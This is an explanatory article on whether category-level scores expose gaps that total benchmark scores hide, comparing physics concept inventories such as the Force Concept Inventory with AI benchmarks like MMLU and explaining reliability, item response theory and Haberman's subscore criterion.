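# Do category-level tests reveal gaps in AI models that total benchmark scores hide?

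## Total scores, category scores and the claim from physics teaching

Most tests produce a single score. A school exam gives a mark, and a benchmark for AI models, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, usually gives a percentage. A diagnostic battery has questions grouped by concept or skill and a separate score for each group, so that a teacher or developer can see which competences are missing. Physics teachers began to build such tests in the 1980s, after finding that students who passed their exams often did not understand the most basic ideas of the course. Researchers who evaluate AI models now ask whether their total scores hide similar gaps.

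The standard example from physics is a collision in which a 2,000 kg truck rams a parked 1,000 kg car and slows down by 5 m/s. A student who has learned that momentum (mass times velocity) is conserved can calculate the car's final speed in one line. The truck loses 2,000 × 5 = 10,000 units of momentum and the car gains the same amount, so the car moves off at 10,000 / 1,000 = 10 m/s. But when asked which vehicle pushed harder on the other, the same student often says the truck. A tutorial on PhysPort, a website of physics teaching materials, gives the typical reasoning: the car reacts more, and anyone would rather be riding in the truck, so the force on the car must be bigger. By Newton's third law the two forces are equal and opposite, and the student's own calculation already implies this. If the contact lasts a tenth of a second, each vehicle's momentum changes by 10,000 units, so the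 average force on each is 100,000 newtons. The car's speed changes twice as much because the car has half the mass.

Mazur (2007), in *Confessions of a converted lecturer*, reported that after a couple of months of teaching, all students can recite Newton's third law and most can apply it in numerical problems, yet many firmly believe that the heavy truck exerts the larger force. Mazur, who taught introductory physics at Harvard, had read this in articles by the researchers Ibrahim Halloun and David Hestenes, and at first assumed that his own students were different. When he gave his students the researchers' test, one asked whether to answer as the course had taught or according to how they actually thought about these things.

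A physics test given to AI models provides a similar example. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) gave three chatbots 21 questions on relative motion that had never appeared online, asking each model every question 30 times. GPT-5.2, then one of OpenAI's leading models, averaged 73%, compared with 62% for 267 first-year physics students. The fourth question asks whether a drone flying straight across a river moves faster or slower as seen from a boat moving along the river than as seen from a bridge. It moves faster as seen from the boat, because the boat's motion adds a component at right angles to the drone's own. While 84% of the students got this right, GPT-5.2 answered all 30 times that it was impossible to tell without knowing the speeds. These runs had the model's reasoning mode off, so it did not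 work through intermediate steps before answering. With reasoning on, its average rose to about 85%, but its score on this question rose only to between 7 and 13%. One question is weak evidence that the model lacks a concept, but the average score did not reveal this failure.

Newer models fail less often, but still unevenly. In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts in *Humanity’s First Exam*, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and closely related versions of a task. Of the wrong answers, 73% were in visual perception. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, designed each original prompt to test one sub-ability so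 that a failure would show where the weakness was. They kept only the original prompts that at least one of five trial models had answered incorrectly, so their figures do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use.

### Items, totals and categories

The benchmark MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has both a total score and category scores. For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) had students collect questions from freely available sources, including practice material for university admission tests and medical licensing exams. A single question or task in a test is called an item. One item asks which blood vessel a surgeon must have damaged, given a patient's test results after a thyroid operation. Another asks whether an encyclopedia salesman can recover damages after a hidden explosive charge injures him on a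 hermit's driveway. Every item has four options, so blind guessing earns 25%. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) analyses a test set of 14,042 items in 57 subjects, while the original paper gives a count of 14,079.

An aggregate score is a single number that averages performance over all items of a benchmark, or over several benchmarks. MMLU's aggregate score is the percentage of right answers. A category score, which educational testing calls a subscore, is performance on the items assigned to one concept, skill or subject. Hendrycks and colleagues reported that the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had an aggregate score of 43.9% on MMLU. Its scores by broad discipline ranged from 36.7% in science, technology, engineering and mathematics to 50.4% in the social sciences. Its scores by subject ranged from 26% in college chemistry, barely better than guessing,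 to 69% in US foreign policy. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that the benchmark's range of subjects made it suitable for finding a model's "blind spots".

A capability gap is a specific competence that a test-taker lacks although its aggregate score suggests otherwise. GPT-3's low chemistry score was not a gap in this sense, because its total MMLU score of 43.9% did not suggest that it knew chemistry. Models now exceed 90% on MMLU, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) note in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. A reader who sees such a total naturally credits the model with competence in all the subjects, so a failure concentrated in one of them would be a surprise.

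The categories differ a lot in size. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) lists 100 test items for abstract algebra, 102 for college physics and 235 for conceptual physics. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) lists 1,534 for the largest subject. When the total score counts every item equally, that subject has about fifteen times the weight of abstract algebra.

### The Force Concept Inventory

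The Force Concept Inventory is the physics test that inspired the comparison with AI. Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer published it in *Force Concept Inventory* (1992) for teachers to use in their own classes. A concept inventory is a multiple-choice diagnostic test of basic concepts whose wrong answers reflect known misconceptions. The first version had 29 questions and the 1995 revision has 30, all in everyday language and with almost no calculation. The paper divides the Newtonian concept of force into six dimensions, including the third law, which four of the original questions test.

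A distractor is a wrong answer option, and in a concept inventory the test writers choose distractors to attract people who hold particular misconceptions. About half of the Inventory's questions come from an earlier test. According to PhysPort, its writers drew on students' written answers to open questions and then refined the items through interviews. In the Inventory's question about a truck and a small car, one wrong option is that the truck pushes and the car does not push back, which Hestenes and colleagues list as a sign of the belief that greater mass implies greater force. Another, that the car gets smashed simply because it is in the way, points to the belief that obstacles exert no force. Their table links 28 misconceptions to particular wrong options. MMLU has no such table, and a wrong answer there usually shows only that the model did not know or could not work out the right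 one.

Hestenes and colleagues warned against giving much weight to any single item, because students who think in Newtonian terms sometimes make mistakes and students who don't sometimes happen to choose the right option. They relied on the pattern across many answers.

### Reliability, item response theory and factor analysis

Psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities that can't be observed directly, has worked for over a century on how far such patterns can be trusted. Some AI researchers now want to borrow its methods. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes a workshop that its organisers held partly because a model may solve a complex differential equation and still rank 2.11 above 2.9.

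Reliability is the share of the variance in test scores that is due to real differences between test-takers rather than chance. If a class's marks have a reliability of 0.9, nine-tenths of their variance reflects real differences between the students. The rest comes from lucky guesses, slips and which questions the examiner happened to pick. Testers estimate reliability by giving a test twice or by comparing the results on its two halves. Other things being equal, a score based on four items is less reliable than one based on thirty, because one lucky guess changes it more.

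A score can be consistent and still mislead. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), a study of language models as graders, distinguishes reliability, the consistency of scores, from validity, whether the scores support the way people interpret them. GPT-5.2 gave the same wrong answer about the drone thirty times, which is perfectly consistent but doesn't show what the model lacked.

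Item response theory is a family of models (statistical models, in this case) that predict the chance of a right answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. The two-parameter version is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where P is the probability of a right answer, θ (theta) the test-taker's ability and b the item's difficulty. The remaining parameter, a, is the item's discrimination, which measures how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker test-takers. Analysts usually set the scale so that average ability is 0 and one standard deviation is 1. Take a test-taker one standard deviation above average (θ = 1), an item of difficulty b = 0 and a discrimination of a = 1.5. Then a(θ − b) = 1.5, exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, and P = 1/1.22, or 82%. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50% whatever the value of a. The formula makes no allowance for guessing, so for multiple-choice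 tests analysts often add a floor.

In this form, the formula uses one number, θ, to represent everything the test-taker can do. Paquin and Jain fitted it to the answers of 1,000 openly available models on MMLU. If the formula predicts that a model has an 82% chance of answering each item in a group correctly, but the model misses nearly all of them, the formula does not fit that model. One possible reason is that the model lacks a competence.

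Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying variables, called factors, that would account for the correlations between scores on different tests. If people who do well on vocabulary also tend to do well on arithmetic, puzzles and everything else in a set of tests, a single underlying ability, called a general factor, may be enough to account for much of the correlation. Charles Spearman proposed a general factor for human intelligence in 1904. Louis Thurstone argued in 1938 for several separate abilities, and Paquin and Jain treat the dispute over MMLU's single score as a continuation of that argument. The closer a set of models comes to having one general ability, the less a reader can learn from their 57 subject scores beyond what the total already shows.

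### Three claims that need separate evidence

The lesson that AI researchers take from physics teaching combines three claims: total scores hide gaps, category scores reveal them, and the categories in use match the real causes of failure. Each of the first two could be true in a case where the next is false.

Because a total score adds up its parts, it can hide a weak one. Whether it does depends on the test-takers. If all competences rose and fell together, a model with a high total would have no gap to hide. Evidence that totals hide gaps must therefore show, as with Mazur's students, both a good result on the conventional test and independent proof that a basic idea is missing.

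The second claim is about the test. A student may answer three questions out of four correctly without understanding Newton's third law. Swackhamer interviewed students about their answers to the Inventory and found that they fairly often chose the right option for the wrong reasons. A test-taker who understands a concept may also score low because the questions are flawed. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded leading models' answers on six physics benchmarks, and 63% of the supposed failures they audited were due to errors in the benchmarks. To support the second claim, a researcher has to show that a low category score recurs on new, sound questions about the same concept, and that test-takers who understand the concept do not score low.

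The drone question bears on the third claim. Its topic is the composition of velocities, but GPT-5.2 answered other questions on that topic correctly in nearly all of its runs. Tufino and colleagues had asked the model to describe each picture before reasoning about it, and in all 30 runs it misread the diagram, taking the drone's path to lean along the direction of the boat. It then applied the correct physics to that misreading. The researchers could judge only the written description, not the model's internal processing, but on their evidence the fault lay in reading diagrams, for which the test has no category. A teacher going by the topic label would instead set the model more problems on the composition of velocities.

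MMLU's subjects raise a similar doubt. They follow school and university curricula, and often the exam a question came from, so two items in one subject may require quite different skills. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* dropped one subject, "miscellaneous", because its items were too mixed to form a coherent domain. The other 56 have more specific names, but the items within each may still test different skills. Participants in a workshop described by Stanford HAI discussed the "jingle fallacy", the mistake of treating two things as the same because they share a name. One of the organisers, Olawale Salaudeen, thought it likely that the traits behind a model's behaviour differ greatly from human ones. If he is right, categories that physics teachers drew from students' mistakes may not fit a model's mistakes.

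## Classroom evidence that exams miss missing concepts

In *The initial knowledge state of college physics students*, Halloun and Hestenes (1985) wanted to measure how a physics course changes students' thinking, independently of the course's own exams. Their test, the Mechanics Diagnostic, was the forerunner of the Force Concept Inventory. Over three years they gave successive versions to more than 1,000 students in introductory college courses. The final version had 36 multiple-choice questions. Eleven graduate students took the test and agreed on the right answer to every question. In interviews, introductory students almost always repeated their written answers, usually gave reasons and did not easily change their minds. Halloun and Hestenes estimated the test's reliability at 0.86 before a course and 0.89 after it.

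Four professors at Arizona State University gave the test in their calculus-based courses, where students began with averages of 50 to 53%. *Multiple Choice Concept Tests*, a dissertation chapter that reviews this research, describes their different teaching styles. One emphasised the logical structure of physics, another relied on demonstrations and had won two teaching awards, a third solved many problems, and the fourth kept close to the textbook. The first three professors' classes each gained 13 percentage points over the course, and the fourth's gained 11.

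Students who began the course with a better grasp of the concepts, as measured by the Diagnostic, did tend to earn better exam marks. Halloun and Hestenes compared Diagnostic scores from before the course with total marks on the exams, which consisted mainly of physics problems and determined almost the entire grade. The correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two scores have no linear relationship, was about 0.56 in each of three classes. Its square is 0.31, so Diagnostic scores accounted for about 31% of the variance in exam marks. But because those scores came from before the course, the correlation can't show how many students finished with good marks and their old misconceptions.

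### The results of 1992

Hestenes and colleagues gave the Force Concept Inventory to more than 1,500 high-school students and 500 university students. The table shows average scores in percent for some of the classes. The last column gives their scores on the Mechanics Baseline, a companion test of problem solving.

| Class | Students | Inventory before | Inventory after | Baseline after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
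| Arizona high schools, regular | 612 | 27 | 48 | 32 |
| Arizona high schools, honors | 118 | 33 | 56 | 37 |
| Malcolm Wells's honors class | 30 | 42 | 78 | 62 |
| Arizona State University, regular | 139 | 52 | 63 | 48 |
| Harvard University, regular | 186 | – | 77 | 66 |

Random guessing earns about 20% on the Inventory, so the regular Arizona classes started only slightly above chance. After a year of physics, they still averaged below 50%. The Harvard class scored much higher, at 77%, but had not taken the test at the start. Mazur, who taught it, later found that new classes averaged about 70% on their first day, which suggests the course had added only 7 or 8 points.

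Wells, a high-school teacher who wrote the Inventory with two others, taught through laboratory work and class discussion instead of lectures. His 30 honors students scored the same as Harvard's, so confusing questions are unlikely to explain low scores elsewhere. Unlike nearly all the other teachers, Wells knew the test, but Hestenes and colleagues wrote that he took care not to teach to it.

### A small car pushing a large truck

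Hestenes and colleagues considered question 13 of the Inventory the key test of Newton's third law. In it, a small car is pushing a large, broken-down truck back to town. Students have to compare the car's push on the truck with the truck's push on the car while the car is still speeding up.

The two forces are equal. If a 1,000 kg car pushes a 4,000 kg truck that rolls without friction, and both speed up at 0.5 m/s², the car pushes the truck with 4,000 × 0.5 = 2,000 newtons and the truck pushes back with 2,000 newtons. The car still speeds up because the road pushes its tyres forward with 2,500 newtons. This leaves a net force of 500 newtons on the car, which accelerates its 1,000 kg at 0.5 m/s². A student who thinks only about the two vehicles overlooks the road's push and concludes that the car must be pushing harder than the truck, or nothing would speed up.

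Hestenes and colleagues use the term "dominance principle" for the underlying belief that the more forceful party in any conflict exerts the greater force. "More forceful" may mean heavier or more active. In this question the truck is heavier and the car is more active, so a wrong answer can show which version a student holds. Students who answer that the truck pushes harder probably associate force with mass, while those who answer that the car does probably associate it with activity. In two other options the truck exerts no force at all, in one case because its engine is off.

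Before the course, 62% of the students in the regular Arizona classes answered that the car pushes harder and 17% that the truck does. Afterwards, 69% chose the car and 9% the truck, while correct answers rose only from 8% to 19%. Many students seem to have stopped thinking that the heavier vehicle pushes harder, but still thought that one of the two must. At Harvard, 57% answered correctly after the course and 39% said that the car pushes harder.

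In question 14, the same car pushes the same truck at a constant speed. The forces are equal for the same reason, yet 64% of the regular Arizona students and 91% of the Harvard students answered correctly. Students probably took the rule that the forces on an object moving at constant speed cancel out, and applied it to the two vehicles' pushes on each other. That rule is about forces on a single object, while the third law is about forces on two different objects. Applying the rule here happens to give the right answer in question 14, but it gives the wrong one in question 13.

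Students can finish a physics degree with the same confusion. Hestenes interviewed 16 first-year graduate students at Arizona State about the questions they had missed, in most cases for more than half an hour. Only two understood every concept in the test perfectly. Three clearly did not understand the third law, as their answers to question 13 had shown, and none of the three could correctly draw the forces on each vehicle. Hestenes then led them to see what would follow if the pushes were unequal. If the car pushed with 2,000 newtons and the truck pushed back with 1,000, the leftover 1,000 newtons would speed up the pair with no help from the road.

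All three had entered a graduate programme, so their earlier exams had evidently not stopped them. In the graduate programme, however, the student with the worst misconceptions failed mechanics, the other two got through the year on probation, and the two students who understood everything were by far the best in the class. A group of 16 is only an illustration, but the students who understood the concepts better did get better marks in graduate mechanics.

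### Exam problems and concept questions compared

Hestenes and colleagues wrote that students with only moderate Inventory scores may do well on conventional tests and get good grades. But their table includes no conventional exam marks, and every class that took both the Baseline and the Inventory scored lower on the Baseline. If students were solving problems without understanding the concepts, one would expect them to score higher on the Baseline.

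*A Mechanics Baseline Test* (Hestenes and Wells, 1992) also reported how individual students' scores on the Inventory and the Baseline were related. In Harvard's regular course, the correlation was 0.68. Some of these students had good Inventory scores and much weaker Baseline scores, but hardly any had the opposite pattern. Few who scored below 60% on the Inventory scored above 60% on the Baseline. Hestenes and Wells concluded that a good Inventory score is necessary for solving problems well but not sufficient, since problem solving also takes other knowledge.

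This counts against the claim about exams only if the Baseline resembles an exam. Hestenes and Wells left out every problem that students could solve by putting numbers into a formula. The Baseline still looks like an exam, with numerical problems and a few questions from Advanced Placement exams, but they intended even the numerical problems to test understanding. A student who relies on memorised procedures would therefore do badly on the Baseline but might still do well on an ordinary exam.

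Mazur made a more direct comparison by putting both kinds of question on the same exam. *Peer Instruction* (Mazur, 1997) gives an example from a Harvard midterm in spring 1991. In the first problem, a battery lights three identical bulbs in series, and closing a switch creates a path around the third bulb. The students had to say whether closing the switch would increase, decrease or not change each of five things: the brightness of the first two bulbs, the brightness of the third, the current from the battery, the voltage across each bulb and the total power. Nearly all the current bypasses the third bulb, so it goes out. The battery now drives current through two bulbs instead of three, so if each bulb's resistance stays the same, the current rises by half and the other two bulbs get brighter.

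In the last problem on the exam, students had to find one current and one voltage in a circuit with two batteries and three resistors. They needed to set up two equations from Kirchhoff's laws (the total current entering a junction equals the total current leaving it, and the voltages around any closed loop add up to zero). Most physicists would call this the harder problem, but the class averaged 6.9 out of 10 on it and 4.9 on the bulb problem. Over 40% of the students believed that closing the switch leaves the battery's current unchanged and just divides it between two paths. They could still get one part of the bulb problem right, because the third bulb would dim in that case too.

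About half the students (52%) had scores within three points of each other on the two problems. Another 39% did substantially worse on the conceptual problem, and 9% did substantially worse on the conventional one. Part of this imbalance reflects the class's lower average on the conceptual problem, and a single problem of each kind is a noisy measure of any student. Stronger evidence comes from the students who scored 0 on the conceptual problem and 10 on the conventional one. They could apply Kirchhoff's laws to a fairly complicated circuit but could not predict what happens in a simple one. Mazur found the same tendency in many similar pairs of problems that semester.

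The averages from Mazur's first use of the concept test would not have shown this. His students did only slightly better on it than on their midterm, which shocked him because the midterm covered rotational dynamics, a much harder topic. To find a gap, he had to compare an easy and a hard question on the same concept.

People with more training make the same mistake about batteries. McDermott, a physicist who studied how people understand electric circuits, reported that only about 15% of high-school physics teachers correctly ranked the brightness of bulbs in a set of circuits. University science teachers outside physics did no better, while graduate teaching assistants and postdoctoral physicists reached about 70%. One common error was to treat the battery as a source of constant current, as many of Mazur's students had. Another was to think that a circuit uses up current. People who made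 the second error could often state that current is conserved.

A 1997 comparison by Steinberg and Sabella makes the wrong answers harder to interpret. *Multiple Choice Concept Tests* describes how students took the Inventory in the last week of classes and their final exam a week later. One Inventory question was about the forces on a lift moving up at a constant speed. The cable's upward pull equals gravity's downward pull, but only 54% of the students said so. On the exam, 90% correctly answered a question about a steel ball on a platform moving down at a constant speed, where the two forces are also equal.

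Memorised formulas don't account for the 90%, even though a good exam result alongside a poor concept-test result is what the claim about exams predicts. The exam question was conceptual too. Students had to draw a diagram of the forces and give an explanation, with nothing to calculate. But the exam counted towards the grade, while students got credit on the Inventory just for taking part. The exam also used the language of a physics class. Many students seem to have been able to use the Newtonian idea, and to have done so when the setting called for it. Mazur's student described the same situation when he asked whether to answer as he had been taught or as he really thought.

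On the third law, students who did better on the Inventory also did better on the exam, but the relationship was loose. The exam showed two carts joined together and speeding up, and asked students to rank the forces. Among students who had answered three or four of the Inventory's third-law questions correctly, 65% correctly identified and compared the forces the carts exerted on each other, compared with 29% of those who had answered only one correctly. Of the 21 students who got the exam problem wrong but explained their reasoning clearly, only six had given an answer to question 13 that fitted that reasoning. Steinberg and Sabella warned that their numbers were small. A wrong answer on the Inventory is evidence that a student does not use the concept in that situation, but weaker evidence that the student lacks it altogether.

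Practice solving problems does not reliably remove the misconceptions. Kim and Pak (2002), in *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems*, studied students in Korea who estimated that they had each solved between 300 and 2,900 textbook problems, with an average of about 1,500. The students had little trouble with formulas or mathematics but still had many of the familiar difficulties with basic mechanics, despite having done more exercises than most physics courses set. The number of problems a student had solved was hardly related to how well they understood the concepts. However, the counts were rough estimates, which weakens any correlation, and even the least practised student had solved hundreds of problems, so the first few hundred may have helped.

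Thornton and Sokoloff (1998), in *Assessing student learning of Newton's laws*, used a different test and found much the same after ordinary teaching. One question on their Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation is what force would keep a sled moving at a constant velocity without friction. The answer is none, but students commonly choose a constant force in the direction of motion. Among 240 students at the University of Oregon, fewer than 20% answered such questions in a Newtonian way either before or after a conventional course, and the average change was about 7%. *The Implications of Cognitive Studies for Teaching Physics* cites Alan Van Heuvelen's similar finding that a typical lecture course raised the share of Newtonian thinkers from 20 to 25%.

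Thornton and Sokoloff tried to rule out other reasons for a low score. They asked about similar motions once in everyday words and once with graphs, and students did about equally badly on both. One of the graph questions is about an object at rest, where common sense gives the same answer as Newton's laws. Between 85 and 95% of students get it right before any teaching, so a student who misses it may be unable to read the graphs. They also found that one of their questions was faulty, with up to 40% of physics professors answering it wrongly, and left it out of their averages.

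Professors who saw the questions beforehand expected most students at a selective university to answer them correctly after a conventional course. They had graded such students for years, so their surprise at the results suggests that exam marks had misled them. This evidence is indirect and doesn't replace comparing each student's marks with their grasp of the concepts.

### Class averages and individual students

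The largest body of evidence is about courses. Richard Hake's survey of 1998 collected results on the Mechanics Diagnostic or the Inventory from 62 courses with 6,542 students. To compare classes that started at different levels, he calculated what fraction of the possible improvement each had achieved:

gain = (average after − average before) / (100 − average before)

For Arizona State's regular course in the table above, this is (63 − 52) / (100 − 52) = 0.23. According to *Multiple Choice Concept Tests*, the 14 conventionally taught courses in the survey also averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of only 0.04. The 48 courses in which students discussed and tested ideas during class averaged 0.48. *Relationship of Individual Student Normalized Learning Gains in Mechanics with Gender* (Hake, 2002) reports a correlation of +0.02 between a course's gain and its starting score, so better-prepared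 classes had no advantage on this measure.

Hake asked teachers to send him their results, and teachers with disappointing results had less reason to reply. This may have made the newer methods look better than they were, but it can hardly explain why conventional courses did so badly. A later analysis, described on PhysPort, covered 31,000 students in 450 classes. The average gain was 0.22 in lecture courses, almost exactly Hake's figure, and 0.39 in interactive courses.

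Better conceptual teaching also tends to improve problem solving. Crouch and Mazur (2001), in *Peer Instruction*, reported that both improved at Harvard after Mazur began interrupting his lectures with conceptual questions for students to discuss. His 1991 class averaged 69.4% on his 1985 final exam, up from the 1985 class's 62.7%. But the two don't always improve together. Between 1994 and 1997, his classes' average on the Inventory rose from 88 to 92%, while their average on the Baseline fell from 76 to 73%.

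Across nine of the classes in the 1992 table, the average Inventory and Baseline scores correlate at about 0.85. Class averages don't show how the two scores combine in each student, so this correlation doesn't establish that either test could stand in for the other.

In a hypothetical example, three classes have two students each. In the first class, one student scores 30 on concepts and 70 on the exam, and the other scores 70 and 30, so the class averages 50 on both. In the second, the students score 40 and 80, and 80 and 40, so the class averages 60 on both. In the third, they score 50 and 90, and 90 and 50, so the class averages 70 on both. The correlation between the class averages is 1, although every class has a student whose exam score is 40 points above their concept score. Across the six students, the correlation is −0.71.

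Real students are far from this extreme, since Inventory and Baseline scores at Harvard had a correlation of 0.68. But that means the Inventory accounts for only 46% of the variance in Baseline scores (0.68 squared). Baseline scores had a standard deviation of 14 points, and among students with the same Inventory score it would still be about 10 points.

A correlation also ignores any difference between the two scores that is the same for every student. If everyone scored exactly 20 points higher on the exam than on the concept test, the correlation would be 1, but the exam would still make every student look better. To find out how many students have good marks but missing concepts, a researcher has to count them, as Mazur did with his pairs of problems.

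Results from hundreds of classes and more than one test provide very strong evidence that conventional courses leave many students without basic Newtonian concepts, but the evidence that exams fail to reveal this is much weaker. Mazur's paired problems show that exams can miss these gaps, and that this was not rare in his class, but nobody in these studies measured how common it is across ordinary exams. It probably depends on the exam. Students can pass an exam that rewards familiar procedures without understanding much, but very few students who did badly on the Inventory scored high on the Baseline, from which Hestenes and Wells had removed the plug-in problems.

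## What a total can hide and what a category score can show

A student who misses all four questions on Newton's third law in the original Force Concept Inventory and gets the other 25 right scores 86%. The total can be this high because those four questions make up only 14% of the test. On any test, the total score and the size of a category together limit how badly a test-taker can have done in that category.

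### The lowest category score a total allows

Let A be a model's accuracy on a test of N items, so that it has made (1 − A)N errors. A category with a share w of the items contains wN of them. The worst case for the category is that every error falls inside it. The model has then missed (1 − A)N of its wN items, which is a fraction (1 − A)/w. Accuracy in the category is therefore at least

1 − (1 − A) / w

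or zero if this number is negative.

A model that scores 90% on MMLU's 14,042 items gets 1,404 wrong. Paquin and Jain count 3,153 items (22.5%) in the 19 subjects that the benchmark's designers classed as science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). If all 1,404 errors were in these subjects, the model would score about 55% in STEM and 100% in the other 38 subjects. The table shows the lowest accuracy, in percent, possible in three parts of MMLU at different total scores.

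| MMLU total | STEM subjects (3,153 items) | Largest subject (1,534 items) | A 100-item subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 55 | 8 | 0 |
| 95 | 78 | 54 | 0 |
| 99 | 96 | 91 | 0 |

A near-perfect total rules out a serious gap in a large category, but it gives almost no information about a small one. A 100-item subject such as abstract algebra makes up 0.7% of MMLU, so getting every item wrong instead of right lowers the total by only 0.7 points. The usual loss would be smaller, because a model that knows no abstract algebra would still get about 25 items right by guessing. If it scores 90% on everything else, its total is 89.5%.

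The total has to exceed 99.3% before it rules out a score of zero on a 100-item subject. Paquin and Jain cite an estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's items have label errors. If that estimate is right, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 94%, which is below that threshold.

Averaging the 57 subject scores, instead of counting every item equally, would help a little. Each subject would then make up 1/57 of the total, so complete failure in one would lower the total by 1.8 points, which many readers would still not notice.

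These are worst cases, and the formula can't show how often models come near them. It does show that a high total alone is no evidence of competence in any particular small subject.

### Sampling error and false alarms

Most benchmark developers already report a score for each category. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that about four-fifths reported scores for subsets of their items. But only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a low category score reflects a real weakness or chance.

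The questions in a category are a sample of all the questions its writers could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses this idea to calculate how far a score might be from the accuracy a model would have over all such questions. For n unrelated items and an observed accuracy p, the 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 80% accuracy on 100 items, the standard error is 0.04, so the 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus 8 points. On all 14,042 MMLU items, it would be plus or minus 0.7 points. Splitting the test into subjects shows differences that the total hides, but makes each score up to twelve times less precise.

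Running the model again on the same questions helps only partly, because it reduces the randomness in the model's answers but not in the choice of questions. In one of Miller's examples, where difficulty is spread evenly, unlimited repetition cuts the variance by at most two-thirds.

The interval also widens when items are related. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has on average 16 questions about each passage. A model that misunderstands a passage may miss several of them, so the 16 questions provide less information than 16 unrelated ones. Accounting for this tripled an Anthropic model's standard error on DROP. Items in one category often share a source or a setting, so an interval of 8 points may be too narrow.

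The formula is unreliable for small categories. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated many tests of 100 items and found that intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The error is clearest for perfect scores. For four correct answers out of four, the formula gives 100% plus or minus zero, while the Wilson interval, one of the replacements that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 51% to 100%. FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, had around 300 problems in 23 categories, and some of those categories had fewer than three problems.

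Having many categories also increases the chance of finding a difference that isn't real. Suppose a model's true accuracy is exactly 80% in each of 57 subjects, and a developer tests whether each subject score differs from 80%, using the usual 5% significance level. On average, about three subjects (57 × 0.05) will appear to differ by chance. If the results are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 95%. With 100 items in each subject, the lowest score would typically be around 70% and the highest around 89%, so a chart of the scores would seem to show strengths and weaknesses that the model doesn't have.

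The standard protection against false alarms is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. A score must then differ by about 13 points instead of 8 to raise an alarm, so the developer will miss more real weaknesses. If true accuracy in one subject is 70%, the ordinary test detects the difference about 70% of the time, and the stricter test detects it less than 25% of the time.

### Haberman's test of a subscore

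Exam boards have argued about the same trade-off for decades, because students and schools want a breakdown of their results. Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, use a real exam for future primary-school teachers to show what can go wrong with such a breakdown. They split its mathematics and science questions into three short versions of similar difficulty, each with ten questions per subject. Everyone had answered all the questions, so the researchers could check whether a weakness on one version reappeared on the others.

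People's category scores often changed from one version of the test to another. Of 6,035 people whose science score put them in roughly the bottom quarter on one version, 34% scored above that level on another version and 49% on the third. A group of 384 people looked strong in mathematics and weak in science on one version. On each of the other versions, only 68% of them did better in mathematics than in science. Among 373 people with the opposite pattern, about 50% repeated it. A teacher who used these ten-item scores to assign extra lessons would have put many people in the wrong class.

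People's science scores on one version of the test correlated at 0.42 with their science scores on another version, but at 0.50 with their total scores on that other version. The total for both subjects predicted how someone would do on new science questions better than the science score did.

Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, turned this comparison into a general criterion. A person's true subscore is the average they would get on one part of a test over many equivalent versions. It can be estimated from their observed subscore or from their observed total, since people who do well overall tend to do well in each part. By Haberman's criterion, a subscore adds value only if it gives a more accurate estimate than the total does.

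Someone who knew nothing about the individuals could guess the group's average for everyone. The mean squared error would then equal the variance of the true subscores. Predicting from an observed score removes a share of this error equal to the squared correlation between that score and the true subscore. For the observed subscore, this share is simply its reliability. For the observed total, it is the squared correlation between the true subscore and the true total, multiplied by the total's reliability. The last factor is there because the tester sees only the observed total, which includes chance errors. So a subscore adds value if

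r(sub) > ρ² × r(total)

where r stands for reliability and ρ (rho) for the correlation between true subscore and true total.

Suppose a subscore has a reliability of 0.80 and the test's total has a reliability of 0.95. If ρ is 0.97, the right-hand side is 0.97² × 0.95 = 0.89. The total then removes 89% of the error and the subscore 80%, so the subscore adds no value. If ρ is 0.85, the total removes 0.85² × 0.95 = 69%, and the subscore is worth reporting. The two remove equal amounts of error when ρ is about 0.92. A correlation near 0.97 is realistic for AI models, since Paquin and Jain estimate a correlation of 0.965 between ability in MMLU's STEM subjects and in the rest.

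Most subscores on real exams fail the criterion. In *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?*, Sinharay (2010) applied it to 25 tests in use, and 16 of them had no subscore that added value. The other nine had at least 24 items per subscore on average, but only some of their subscores passed. In Sinharay's simulations, a subscore needed about 20 items to add value, and a correlation below about 0.85 with the other subscores after correction for chance errors. *Calculating the number of marks needed in a subtest*, a Cambridge Assessment paper, reports that 16 out of 94 subtests added value.

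A subscore can be reliable and still not pass. *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value* (Feinberg and Wainer, 2014) reports that two of the six subscores passed on an exam taken by doctors in training. One of those two had a reliability of 0.86 and a corrected correlation of only 0.41 with the rest of the exam. Another subscore had a reliability of 0.73 but failed, because its corrected correlation was 0.97 and the total predicted the true subscore much better than the observed subscore did.

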